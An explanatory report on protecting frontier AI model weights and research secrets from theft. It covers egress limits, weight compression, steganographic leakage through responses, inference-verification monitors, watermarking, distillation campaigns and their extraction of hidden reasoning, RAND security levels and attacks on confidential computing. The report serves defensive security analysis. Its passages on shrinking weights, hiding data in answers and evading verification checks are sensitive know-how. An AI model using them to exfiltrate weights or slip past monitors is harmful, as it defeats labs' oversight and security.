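*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) represents a model like GPT-4 as 1.8 trillion parameters at 16 bits each, or 3.6 terabytes. At 10 gigabits a second, copying that out takes about 48 minutes, probably too little time for anyone to react. At 1 megabit a second it takes about 333 days, and a thief with a 1% chance of being caught each day would succeed only 3.5% of the time.

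The thief can improve these odds by shrinking the file first. A file one-sixteenth the size takes 21 days to send out at the slower speed, and the thief succeeds about 81% of the time.

These results depend heavily on *p*, which nobody knows. Brown and colleagues chose 0.1% because they expected attackers to adjust their activity to avoid notice.

| Daily chance of detection | Full file (333 days) | One-sixteenth of the size (21 days) |
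|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 72% succeed | 98% succeed |
| 1% | 3.5% succeed | 81% succeed |
| 5% | almost none succeed | 34% succeed |

If 0.1% is right, a limit of 1 megabit a second gives little protection even against a thief who doesn't compress anything. The lab would need a much lower limit, or people and software better at noticing thefts.

Brown and colleagues acknowledge that their formula doesn't account for the fact that a faster transfer may be easier to notice. If *p* rises in proportion to the speed, slowing down doesn't help the thief, because the lower risk each day is offset by the extra days the transfer takes. The overall risk then depends almost entirely on the size of the file, which makes compression even more valuable.

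### How much has to leave anyway

A lab can't set the limit below what its customers need. Greenblatt thought this might still be low enough, because the total output of a lab's best model may not be much larger than the model. He imagined a 100-terabyte future model that writes a short book for each of the 8 billion people on Earth, or about 800 trillion tokens in all. If the lab could compress this text to 0.1 bits per token, it would take up 10 terabytes, so a thief who replaced all of it with weights would get only a tenth of the model.

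The compression would use a second, weaker model whose theft the lab could accept, with copies running inside and outside the protected area. The strong model's answer crosses the boundary as corrections to the weak model's predictions, so predictable words take almost no data to send.

The example is optimistic. In a small experiment for the proposal, compression got below 1 bit per token, but Greenblatt thought 0.1 bits was unlikely without further measures. At 1 bit per token, the books would take up as much space as the model. Leading models may also be much smaller than he imagined. Kimi K3's weights are 1.4 terabytes, so the same books would take up about 70 times as much space as the weights.

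Greenblatt, who says he isn't a security expert, gave a 25% chance that upload limits could cheaply guarantee that nobody gets the weights out without defeating physical security. He gave a 60% chance that serious work on compression and limits would be a useful layer of defence even without a guarantee. The second estimate seems easier to justify, since a thief can't use all of the outgoing data to carry weights without ruining the answers customers receive.

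Rinberg and colleagues have since roughly halved the compressed size of chatbot conversations by training small add-ons to the shared model for different topics, such as code or fiction. In their tests, asking the strong model to rewrite its answer tersely also roughly halved the compressed size.

Their most extreme method sends only ten bits. A small model drafts an answer, asks the large model ten yes-or-no questions about it, then revises the draft. On several mathematics, science and coding tests, the method fixed 7% to 72% of the problems that the large model could solve and the small one could not. But the small model often did nearly as well when it answered its own questions, and sometimes did better. Much of the improvement therefore came from the small model checking its work rather than from the ten bits, and the method is still far from replacing ordinary answers.

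A lab can also choose not to send some of the data. Customers usually don't need a model's intermediate reasoning or discarded drafts, and researchers can analyse results inside the protected area and take out only the summary.

Audio and video are a much bigger problem. Brown and colleagues considered a thief who hides pieces of the weights inside ordinary responses (steganography) and collects them through customer accounts. They assumed at most 200,000 such accounts a day, with hidden data making up at most a tenth of each response. The times below are based on those upper limits. The last column assumes that the thief has shrunk the weights to 1/32 of their size, which the paper calls extreme compression.

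| What each account receives per day | Data per account | Time for the full 3.6 terabytes | Time after compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 pages of text | 30 kilobytes | 16 years | 188 days |
| The text and one image | 1.5 megabytes | 118 days | 4 days |
| The text, the image and 30 minutes of voice | 30 megabytes | 6 days | 4.5 hours |
| All of these and 30 minutes of video | 1.2 gigabytes | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

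An egress limit that allows for heavy video use therefore does little to stop someone from stealing the weights. The paper's remedy is to run the language model on different servers from the systems that produce sound and pictures, so that only text has to leave the most protected machines. This wouldn't work for a model that generates the audio or video itself.

### How far the weights shrink

Labs already compress models to make them cheaper to run, but the compressed model has to run fast and work right away. A thief can accept a damaged copy and repair it later with some training. Brown and colleagues took advantage of this by replacing groups of weights with the closest match from a short list of typical patterns, then compressing the remaining errors in the same way.

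The researchers first tried the compression on Qwen2-1.5B, an open model with 1.5 billion parameters. At 1.15 bits per parameter, its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell only from 56.5 to 54.9. The paper calls this sixteenfold compression, but 16 bits divided by 1.15 is about fourteenfold. Repairing the compressed model took 1 billion tokens of training, about 0.01% of what Qwen had used to train the original. A model with random weights scored no better than guessing after the same repair, so the abilities must have come from the compressed file.

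At 0.58 bits per parameter, the model's MMLU score fell to 48.4. That score may understate the damage, because the model also became noticeably worse at predicting ordinary web text.

The losses were larger on the 7-billion-parameter version. Its score fell from 70.5 to 61.2 at 2.26 bits and to 48.5 at 1.5 bits. It had only a twentieth as much repair training, so more might have recovered some of the difference. But at 2.26 bits the new method was less than one point better than an existing one designed for everyday use.

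Brown and colleagues suggest in their abstract that attackers could compress models by 16 to 100 times with minimal trade-offs. The high end of that range is much less certain. It relies on Llama-3-70B, a model with 70 billion parameters, whose compressed weights stayed numerically close to the originals even at 0.1 bits per parameter. The researchers didn't test whether that compressed model could still answer questions. Larger models seemed easier to compress by this measure, but small errors in the weights can add up to large errors in the answers.

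Some of this compression is also already in use. Moonshot AI publishes Kimi K3 at four bits per weight, so compressing it to 1.15 bits would make the file about three and a half times smaller, not fourteen times. The file would still be only 0.4 terabytes. The thief would have to compress the model on the lab's own machines, where the extra computing might attract attention.

### Three changes to the weights

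Brown and colleagues tested three ways for a lab to protect the weights themselves. The first was to train the model a little more so that its weights had fewer patterns that compression could use. This made the compressed file only 3% to 10% larger, which would lengthen the 21-day theft in the earlier example to about 23 days.

The second, an earlier proposal by Buck Shlegeris, is to keep changing the weights in ways that cancel out. For instance, some calculations in a model depend only on the product of two tables of weights. The lab can alter both tables without changing the product, so users notice nothing, but a piece stolen on Monday no longer fits one stolen on Tuesday. However, the thief can use the unchanged product as a fixed reference to convert the pieces back to a common form. Brown and colleagues repaired a single converted layer with little effort. Repairing a whole model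 at once was much harder, so the defence may still make some extra work for a thief, but they concluded that it wasn't enough by itself.

The third was a forensic watermark, a hidden message in the weights that records when and where the lab made that copy. The software spread the 128-bit message across many weights in one layer as tiny changes, with an error-correcting code in case some were lost. Adding it took a tenth of a second. The watermark held up best of the defences, remaining fully readable after further training on 1.2 million tokens.

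Brown and colleagues didn't test whether a thief could deliberately remove the watermark. It's also unclear whether the mark would survive compression to about one bit per weight, which discards most of the fine detail. Even a perfect watermark doesn't prevent theft, and the lab can read it only after obtaining the stolen weights. The lab might obtain them if a criminal group sells or publishes them, but an intelligence service that runs its copy in secret has no reason to let anyone examine it.

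### Checking that the answers are real

Labs can also look for stolen data hidden in a model's answers. Karvonen proposed using a language model to flag text that looks improbable. This would catch crude attempts, but a careful thief can hide data in text that reads naturally.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) instead checks whether the model would have written the answer. A model calculates a probability for each possible next token, and the software picks one using random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. Anyone with the same model, prompt and seed should get the same answer, apart from occasional differences caused by rounding. In the paper's experiments, rounding could have changed the next token only about 2% of the time.

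The lab logs every request, answer and seed. A separate, trusted server reruns a random sample and flags tokens that the model was very unlikely to have produced. The server can check a whole answer in one pass, which takes much less computing than generating the answer. If 1% of answers contain hidden data, a random sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one.

A thief who wants to avoid the flags can hide data only where more than one token would pass. If *k* tokens would pass at some point in the answer, the choice between them can carry at most log₂ *k* bits, or one bit for two tokens. Rinberg and colleagues added up this capacity for Qwen3-30B, an open model with 30 billion parameters, and found that a thief could use less than 0.5% of the information in the answers to carry stolen data. That makes the theft at least 200 times slower, so a 1-terabyte model that would otherwise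 take about a day to smuggle out would take more than 200 days.

With a 1% daily chance of detection by other means, the thief's chance of success would fall from 99% to about 13%. But if the thief could compress the weights fourteenfold, the theft would take only about two weeks and succeed 87% of the time. The lab would still be safer than without the check, but much less safe than if the theft took 200 days.

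The paper's abstract gives the false alarm rate as below 10⁻², or 1%, but the main text gives it as 10⁻² per cent, or 0.01%. At 1%, an honest answer of 500 tokens would set off five alarms on average, while at 0.01% only about one such answer in 20 would set off any. The lower figure is probably right, since the charts show the rate in per cent.

The result might also be worse on a large commercial service, because normal variation between answers may be greater there, which would give a thief more room to hide data. When Rinberg and colleagues repeatedly sent one prompt to OpenAI's 4o-mini with a fixed seed, the answers diverged at about 5% of points, compared with 0.2% for a small Llama model on their own machines. The method also assumes that the intruder can't tamper with the logs, the seeds or the checking server, and can't predict which answers the server will sample.

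Checking answers afterwards detects a theft but doesn't stop it. If an intruder controlled 10,000 servers and each leaked a ten-thousandth of the weights, the whole model could be stolen before anyone investigated the first alarm. A lab could hold back each answer until it passes the check, which would make users wait, or combine the checks with a firm egress limit for the whole site.

### Ways around the limit

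None of this helps if someone takes the weights out on a drive. A drive that holds a few terabytes fits in a pocket, so the file's size does little to stop a technician who can plug one into the right machine. Greenblatt suggested a data centre with a single entrance, searches of everyone who leaves, and maintenance staff who work in groups and watch each other. He conceded that searches might miss storage devices that contain no metal.

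Labs also move weights between data centres for legitimate reasons, such as running a new model in more places. These transfers need fast connections, and a thief who can redirect a transfer or who controls the receiving end doesn't have to exceed any limit. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for defence against the strongest states, would ban direct network links between the areas that hold the weights and require any transfer above the outgoing limit to travel on encrypted drives. The draft acknowledges that this could make it infeasible to train one model across several sites, and lists the problem as an open question.

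An egress limit also won't stop a thief who has already copied an encrypted backup from a less protected system, because the thief needs only the key, which is small enough to get through any limit. The training methods that Aschenbrenner worried about most are small enough to get through too.

An intruder who controls the servers may not need to copy the weights out. Greenblatt warned that hackers could run the model where it is, without the lab's monitoring, and send out only the answers. He thought this would probably be much less bad than losing the weights, though it could still cause huge problems. He also guessed that a lab could make it hard for hackers to do this without eventually being detected.

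## Copying the abilities without taking the file

A rival can buy a model's answers from the lab and, with enough of them, train its own model to do many of the same things. This is called distillation. A rival that learns the lab's methods can also build a comparable model from scratch. In both cases the weights stay in the data centre, so the defences described so far do little to help.

### How distillation works

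Someone sends a strong model (the teacher) a large number of prompts, saves the answers and trains another model (the student) to give the same ones. For a prompt *x* and an answer made up of the tokens *y*₁ to *yₙ*, training changes the student's weights to reduce

L = −Σ log *q*(*yₜ* | *x*, *y*₁, …, *yₜ*₋₁)

where *q* is the probability the student gives to the teacher's next token. The loss falls as the student gets better at predicting what the teacher would write.

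Labs routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions, as Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) points out. They can train the student on the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, which contain much more information than the single token it outputs. An outsider usually sees only the text, but can also have the teacher grade the student's attempts and use the grades for reinforcement learning.

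The most valuable text is the reasoning trace, the working a model writes out before it answers. The answer to a mathematics problem may be a single number, while the trace contains the steps that led to it. Labs therefore hide the traces or show customers only a summary.

According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), distillation can transfer a model's general reasoning ability. In the company's own research, it also helped student models develop dangerous biological and hacking abilities, even when the saved exchanges contained little about those subjects. The teacher's safeguards did not transfer. Anthropic gives no figures for this research and has a commercial interest in stopping distillation, but the result is plausible because reasoning is useful in almost every subject.

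However, the student has its own architecture and earlier training, which limit how much it can learn from the teacher's answers, so it does not become a copy of the teacher. Its developer still needs a lot of computing power, and Anthropic argues that large-scale distillation requires advanced chips.

### What the labs have reported

Complaints about distillation go back at least to 2024, when Microsoft's researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API, according to Just Security. In February 2026 Anthropic said that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic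 to it within 24 hours.

Anthropic soon reported larger numbers. Reuters' *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026) describes a June letter in which Anthropic counted 28.8 million exchanges with Claude by people affiliated with Alibaba in about six weeks. By September, Anthropic had identified campaigns by seven Chinese labs since its first disclosure and had given totals for five. The daily averages below are calculated from those totals.

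| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | 20,000 |

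The other two were SenseTime, which bought saved conversations from data vendors, and MiniMax, which Anthropic says ran its own resale service through a shell company.

Not all of these exchanges became training data. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and presented its answers as their own. Moonshot did this almost 300,000 times in ten days and saved at least some of the exchanges. Alibaba also used Claude as a research assistant to help develop training environments and new architectures. This help may have been worth as much to Alibaba as the saved answers.

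### Getting at the hidden reasoning

Anthropic withholds Claude's raw reasoning from customers and instead returns a reference that its servers can use to look up the reasoning later in the conversation. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek got around this by saving the reference and having Claude turn it back into text in a new session.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes a similar problem, with activity going back to the first week of July 2026. The operators extracted the protected reasoning by manipulating their interactions with the models, without breaking OpenAI's encryption or getting into a database. OpenAI attributed part of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot, but Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, notes that it offered no hard evidence for this.

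In October researchers at Xint reported another weakness, which Townsend (2026), in *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals*, describes as a flaw in OpenAI's compaction process. Compaction shortens a long conversation so that a model can continue it. The flaw let the researchers move reasoning traces from one OpenAI model to another, which could make it cheaper to distil a rival. If traces can be moved, a strong model's reasoning is probably only as well hidden as it is in the least protected model that can read it. The researchers showed that the extraction was possible, but this is not evidence that a Chinese company used the flaw.

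### How much of the Chinese models came from distillation

The US government thinks distillation explains most of China's progress. In a joint advisory of September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accuse six companies of distillation and call it the core of their development strategy, "not merely a supplement". The agencies infer this from the size and sophistication of the campaigns. But the size of a campaign is much better evidence of how much the companies wanted the data than of how much it improved their models.

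The advisory's dates also conflict with the models' release dates. It says that between late 2024 and mid-2025 DeepSeek distilled models including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to train R1 and V3. GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September, months after R1. DeepSeek may have used them for later versions of V3, but then the advisory's dates are wrong. The advisory's list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, a model whose weights OpenAI has released publicly.

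The most disputed case is Kimi K3. The agencies say Moonshot trained it on significant amounts of data from Claude Fable 5. Moonshot denies that K3 is a distilled copy. Huang Zhenxin, its head of enterprise business, attributed K3's improvement to original architecture and said a new optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the weights) had halved the cost of reaching a given performance. Dean Ball of OpenAI, who criticised K3's release, conceded that distillation couldn't account for its performance.

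华尔街见闻's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼* reports a reply from Randy Xia, a Moonshot employee, who pointed out that Fable came out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, and joked that training a frontier model in 15 days must be a world record. The short gap is a good argument against the idea that Moonshot built K3 from Fable's answers. Fable could still have played a smaller role, because a company can add another model's answers during post-training, after most of the work is done. Moonshot could also have used earlier Claude models.

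The Chinese Ministry of Commerce rejects the accusations as lacking "any actual evidence" and says many American companies distil Chinese models, in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026). In July, independent researchers also complained about the lack of evidence, according to *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026), but Anthropic and the agencies published more detailed accounts in September. Those accounts make it likely that several Chinese companies distilled American models on a large scale, but they don't show how much this improved the Chinese models.

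### What distillation does to the case for guarding weights

An egress limit does not protect against distillation, because it has to let the model's answers reach customers. A lab could reach SL5 and still have many of its model's abilities copied this way.

But a lab has more control over a distiller than over a thief. It can look for thousands of accounts that send similar prompts, require proof of identity and close the accounts. The distiller also has to query each new model again. Anthropic says Zhipu tried to distil Fable's hacking ability, gave up because the safeguards made the results worse, and switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American lab's best model. If that is right, one lab's defences may mostly send distillers to its competitors.

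The agencies recommend subtly altering the answers sent to suspected distillers to make those answers less useful for training. But an honest customer flagged by mistake would also get worse answers without knowing it. The law isn't much help either. A Chinese compliance specialist quoted in Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026) said that neither American nor Chinese law clearly defines distillation. Nvidia, Meta and Microsoft have urged policymakers not to confuse ordinary distillation with unauthorised access to data.

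### Secrets that fit in a conversation

Aschenbrenner considered methods more urgent to protect than weights, and RAND's follow-up report gives some support to his view of the methods' value. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power language models needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. That is nearly a threefold gain in efficiency each year, close to Aschenbrenner's figure.

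These methods, known as algorithmic insights, range from new architectures to tricks for running models cheaply. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. A rival that had learned of it before publication would not have gained a model, but could have made every model it trained afterwards more useful.

With an egress limit of 1 megabit a second, stealing a model's weights could take most of a year, but a page of notes would get out in about a fortieth of a second. The notes may also be in an employee's email, on a whiteboard or in someone's memory, so a lab can't keep them all on a few guarded servers. The most valuable insights aren't any harder to steal. For example, the attention mechanism behind nearly all current language models is simple enough to leak through an overheard phone call.

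Secrecy can't protect every insight. Once a company sells a model that reasons before it answers, competitors know that the idea works, even if they don't know how the company trained it.

The researchers consulted 20 experts and identified 44 ways an attacker could obtain algorithmic insights. These fall into the same nine categories as the 38 ways to obtain model weights that RAND identified.

| Category | Routes to weights (2024) | Routes to insights (2026) |
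|---|---|---|
| Software flaws | 4 | 3 |
| Stolen credentials | 4 | 3 |
| Attacks on access control | 4 | 2 |
| Ways around access control | 3 | 2 |
| AI-specific flaws | 5 | 5 |
| Isolated networks and eavesdropping | 3 | 9 |
| Physical entry | 7 | 9 |
| Suppliers | 3 | 4 |
| People | 5 | 7 |

The number of routes in the first four categories, which are mostly ordinary hacking, falls from 15 to 10, while the number that rely on eavesdropping, physical entry or people rises from 15 to 25. Part of this change comes from splitting and merging routes, so the totals don't measure danger. But six routes are new, including reading a screen over someone's shoulder, drawing secrets out of an employee in conversation, and learning them from a former employee. The experts worried most about people, including honest employees who say too much at a conference or a party. A lab's own AI tools can also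 leak secrets, for example if a coding assistant that can read all the company's code reveals part of it to someone who shouldn't see it.

The main remedy is to divide the secrets into compartments, each with its own access list, so that no single employee or stolen laptop exposes them all. The five insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5) correspond to the same five classes of attacker as the security levels for weights. Each insight level adds protections to those of the level below it and those of the weight level with the same number.

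| Level | Examples of what it adds | Effect on work |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Software that detects intrusions on important devices and networks; private test versions of models | Very little |
| ISL2 | Sharing sensitive research only with teams that need it; encrypted disks and messages; exit procedures for leavers | Very little |
| ISL3 | Sensitivity labels; formal compartments with their own confidentiality agreements; no personal devices; limits on copying and screenshots; monitoring for unusual behaviour | Noticeable |
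| ISL4 | Networks with no outside connection; two people present for the most sensitive material; shielded and soundproof rooms; travel rules; false information planted to trace leaks | Changes how the company operates |
| ISL5 | Government clearance or an equivalent; no remote work; nobody in more than one top compartment; living quarters on site | Security comes before keeping work going |

Some of these measures would damage the research they protect. AI researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different areas, which is difficult if nobody may work in two compartments. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues accept that a lab might reasonably choose level 4 for its weights and only level 2 for its insights. That seems sensible for a lab that mainly fears misuse of a finished model, but less so for one that wants to keep a technical lead over China.

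### If open models catch up anyway

Some people go further and argue that expensive protection for the weights is a waste if anyone can download a comparable model a few months later, because a thief gains only those months.

Bengio and colleagues estimate the gap at under a year. Moonshot's K3, released in July 2026, was the first open model to lead Frontend Code Arena, which ranks models on building the visible parts of websites and apps. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that K3 matched some abilities of the best American systems. In September, Anthropic warned that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 rivalled its own Claude Mythos at hacking, according to *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026). Neither example shows that a Chinese model had caught up at everything, and a good score on one ranking can hide weaknesses elsewhere. Still, the weights of a model that has been on sale for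 a year are probably worth little to a thief.

The argument is much weaker for a lab's best unreleased model. People usually measure the gap between closed and open models from the day the closed model comes out, but its weights exist before then. Suppose a lab finishes a model six months before releasing it, and an open model matches it six months after the release. The published gap is six months, but someone who steals the weights on the day the model is finished has a year's lead. If the model is good at finding software flaws, the thief could use that year to attack systems before their owners have fixed them.

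Rivals also need access to a model to distil it. Anthropic says it has seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, neither of which is open to the general public. If distillation is part of the reason open models follow so quickly, restricting access should widen the gap and make the weights more valuable to steal.

Z.ai's GLM-5.3 apparently matched Mythos at hacking without being distilled from it. Withholding one model doesn't stop a rival from reaching the same ability through its own research or another lab's product. A lab therefore can't count on a long lead, even for an unreleased model, or on a short one, since nothing obliges Chinese companies to keep publishing their weights. It has to design its security before it knows how far ahead its next model will be.

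## How to guard weights like a high-value secret

A careful startup at SL2 still trusts its whole development team with the weights. At SL3, a lab has to plan for a thief on the team. At SL4, it also has to plan for intelligence agencies that know about software flaws nobody else has found, and at SL5, for a state that spends years on the theft. RAND's list of security measures for each level includes everything listed for the levels below it.

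### SL3: few copies and no direct access

At SL3 the lab keeps its weights in a small number of centrally managed places, perhaps one each for training, research and the public service. Researchers can't make extra copies at will. The lab uses the machines that hold the weights for nothing else and doesn't share them with a cloud provider's other customers. Anyone coming in from the street must pass at least two locked doors or staffed checkpoints to reach them. Guards check for intruders about every hour and search the premises thoroughly for hidden devices about once a month.

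The biggest change for researchers is that they can no longer simply open the file, however much the lab trusts them. RAND suggests three other ways for them to work with the model:

- They can use functions that the security team has certified as hard to abuse. One takes text and returns the model's answer, and others support fine-tuning.
- They can run any code they like on a server that releases very little data. RAND's example is 400 kilobytes an hour, or about 130 pages of text.
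- They can work freely on computers with no outside connection, in a room that nobody can carry storage devices into or out of.

Certifying a function is difficult because the ways it can leak weights aren't always obvious. If a function returns one weight at a time, an engineer can run it repeatedly until it has returned all of them. An engineer could also extract the weights with a tool that lets them choose any formula for measuring the model's errors. Much of the popular software for debugging models or studying their internals gives users full access to the weights, so normal use of it breaks the SL3 rules.

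RAND's numbers for the limited server aren't quite consistent. RAND wants less than 1% of the weights to leave in a year, but it also suggests a quota of 1 gigabyte a month for each researcher, and it mentions a limit of 50 accounts in one place and 100 people in another. Together, those researchers could take out 0.6 to 1.2 terabytes a year, and Kimi K3's weights take up only 1.4 terabytes. The quota is still useful because an intruder would have to control nearly all of the accounts to take that much, but the limit on the number of accounts matters as much as the limit on data.

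RAND would let at most 50 people use the isolated room and at most 20 make copies of the weights. Permissions would expire unless renewed. Several people, including a senior executive such as the head of information security, would have to approve each time the full weights were copied to a new data centre. At least two people would have to approve any change to sensitive code, with no override that lets one person push a change through. The experts disagreed strongly about these limits. Some thought the weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others thought such a cut was unnecessary or impossible.

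The insider programme starts with background checks on all employees. Those with access to the weights also go through extensive screening every six months. The lab trains everyone to report worrying behaviour, because colleagues often notice it. In a US Defense Department study of employees convicted of taking data, people around them had noticed something in almost 40% of cases. A lab that relied only on such reports would still miss most thieves.

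At this level, the security team has at least two dozen people or 5% of staff, whichever is larger. Outside testers get a large budget, the source code and employees' credentials so they can find out what a dishonest engineer could do.

The lab also needs two independent layers of security. Each layer has to protect the weights even if the other has failed. Testers attack each one separately, and the system fails the test if they break either. Two firewalls from the same company would probably not count, because one flaw could let an attacker through both.

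### SL4: hardware instead of software rules

An intelligence agency may have a stock of zero-days, so at SL4 the lab can't rely on software alone to enforce critical rules. It keeps the weights in a protected area, either a single machine or up to a whole data centre, with a few well-defined connections to the outside. The lab's machines need at least a room of their own, and RAND suspected that no standard cloud service would be good enough.

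Several of the measures depend on the physical properties of equipment:

- The cables leading out can carry only a limited amount of data, for example 5% of the size of the weights in a year.
- Requests to the model pass through simple chips that can't run any other program.
- Activity logs leave through a data diode, a device that lets data flow in only one direction, so an intruder can't go back and edit them.
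- The lab removes cameras, speakers and wireless parts from the machines wherever it can, and blocks unused USB ports with glue.

A change to the code that handles the weights must wait at least 24 hours before taking effect. Otherwise an attacker who had taken over two employees' laptops could propose and approve a change overnight, before anyone else saw it. The lab also plants a program inside the protected area that tries to copy itself and contact the internet. If it ever succeeds, the lab knows that the area is not fully isolated.

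People with direct access to the weights come under a programme modelled on the one for American personnel who work with nuclear weapons. The security team grows to about 100 people, including at least ten who have worked against state hackers. It can veto product decisions. The lab also vets its investors, since a large shareholder can put pressure on it.

Some of these measures were not yet feasible when RAND published its list. A lab is supposed to audit the code inside all its hardware, but the gap was particularly large for network cards and AI chips. Popular machine learning platforms would probably fail a strict security review because they include so many outside components. A lab would have to put great effort into securing them or write its own.

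The output limit is also hard to combine with a popular service. For a model the size of Kimi K3, 5% is 70 gigabytes a year. A million people each receiving one page of text a day would use that up in just over three weeks. Compression would help, and a lab could divide its users among many protected areas, each with its own allowance. But an intruder who controlled several areas could take a different piece of the weights from each. RAND said that setting the limit needed more research, and its experts had a "heated debate" over whether any such limit could work without severely harming legitimate use.

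### Confidential computing and the attacks on it

Encryption normally protects a file on a disk or on its way across a network. But a computer has to decrypt the weights to use them, and anyone who controls the machine at that point can read them from its memory. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this. The processor sets aside a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that the machine's operating system can't read. Before the lab sends the key that unlocks the weights, the processor signs a statement of which software is running in that area, a check called attestation.

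RAND adds strict conditions. The key must be generated inside the protected area and never leave it. Only audited code may run there, and it may output only the model's answers. The hardware must also resist physical attacks, which AI chips with confidential computing did not do in 2024.

Two attacks published in October 2025 showed why that last condition matters. In TEE.fail, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix placed a device costing less than $1,000 between a server's processor and its memory, and recovered the secret keys that Intel processors use for attestation. With those keys they could also make an unprotected Nvidia AI chip appear to be protected. On AMD processors they recovered signing keys from software running inside the protected area, but not the attestation keys. In Battering RAM, researchers in Belgium and Britain got past similar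 protections on older memory with a $50 device. Intel and AMD responded that their products were not designed to stop physical attacks of this kind.

Other attacks need no tools. In January 2026, researchers at CISPA, a German security institute, disclosed StackWarp, a flaw in AMD processors that let whoever controlled a server interfere with programs that the processor was supposed to protect from them. AMD released a fix.

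Confidential computing is still useful against an intruder who breaks in over the internet, as long as the lab installs fixes promptly. It gives much less protection when the weights are on machines in someone else's building. Even a lab with a well-guarded building is at risk, because an attacker could buy a server, extract its attestation key and use the key to pose as a secure machine. The lab therefore has to check both that a machine's signature is valid and that the machine is one of its own. A lab also shouldn't count confidential computing and guards as two independent layers against a physical attack, because confidential computing currently fails once an attacker gets past the guards.

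In their draft, Thiergart and colleagues describe two further gaps. In Nvidia's Blackwell generation of AI chips, some of the protection depends on the separate main processor, so an attacker who defeats that processor may get at the AI chip too. They want each AI chip to control its own protection. An attacker might also extract data by combining several approved operations, each harmless alone, in a particular order. They suggest having the chip check the order of operations, but leave open whether this would work for tasks such as training.

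Despite these problems, experts favour confidential computing. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders from industry, government and civil society what AI security needed most, and it ranked fourth in importance. Most current work on it covers only models that are answering questions, although training involves the same weights and often more people.

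### What SL5 adds

RAND wrote in 2024 that no organisation could yet reach SL5. It tried to leave out measures that needed entirely new research, but several it included did not exist as products.

| Area | What RAND adds at SL5 |
|---|---|
| Storage | A network with no connection to the outside, or tamper-proof modules built for AI |
| Data leaving the isolated network | Rare, with approval from several people; at most 50 gigabytes a month in total, on encrypted devices that can each hold at most 1% of the weights |
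| Leaking signals | Added noise and delays, and computing times that don't depend on the values of the weights |
| Hardware | Formal proof that the most critical parts work as designed; parts made in-house or recommended by a source such as the national security agencies |
| Software | Written in-house, or developed or recommended by an extremely reliable source |
| Building | Several armed guards at all times, and frequent inspections for drill holes, swapped cables and listening devices |
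| People | Nobody works alone with the system; executives and staff with sensitive access get bodyguards or similar protection |
| Lost keys | No way to recover them, so the data is gone for good |
| Repairs | No exceptions to the security rules, even if the service is down |
| Finding flaws | A dedicated team that looks for new zero-days in anything the lab relies on |
| Layers | Eight independent ones |

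Most of these measures are expensive but familiar. A lab can hire armed guards or ban repairs that break the rules once it is willing to accept the consequences. The hardware is a much bigger obstacle. Engineers can formally prove properties of a small, simple chip, but Gekker and colleagues think this is probably impractical for ordinary processors with billions of transistors.

The list also contains a mistake. RAND wants the module's enclosure to meet "Security Level 6" of FIPS 140-3, the American standard for devices that hold cryptographic keys, but that standard has only four levels. RAND adds that the standard may not be enough and that labs should ask national security agencies for advice.

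RAND thought reaching SL5 would probably require those agencies' help. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo has since proposed a national programme to develop what is missing.

### How the US government guards its own secrets

SL5 calls for anything that holds the weights to have protection equivalent to what the government requires for Top Secret and "sensitive compartmented" information. Under Executive Order 13526, information is Top Secret if its release could be expected to cause "exceptionally grave damage" to national security. A person may see it only if the government has found them eligible, they have signed a secrecy agreement and they need the information for their work. Sensitive compartmented information comes from intelligence sources and methods. Agencies divide it into compartments with separate access lists, so even someone with a Top Secret clearance can't read most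 of it.

The order applies only to information that the government owns, produces or controls, so a private lab's weights are not classified under it, however dangerous they are. The lab can copy the order's rules, but a thief would not face the laws that punish people for leaking classified information.

Some of the rules suit model weights better than others.

| Rule | What it involves | How well it suits a lab |
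|---|---|---|
| Clearance | A government investigation of a person's past, finances and foreign contacts; normally only for US citizens | Poorly, because labs can't see government records and employ many foreigners |
| Need to know | Access only to the compartments a job requires | Well for the weights, which few people have to handle; less well for research |
| SCIF | A sealed, alarmed and soundproofed room with no phones | Well for offices; data centres need an adapted version |
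| Two-person control | Two authorised people have to approve an action | Well for copying weights or changing access; far too slow for each customer's question |
| Air gap | No connection between secret networks and the internet | Well for training and internal research; impossible for a public service |

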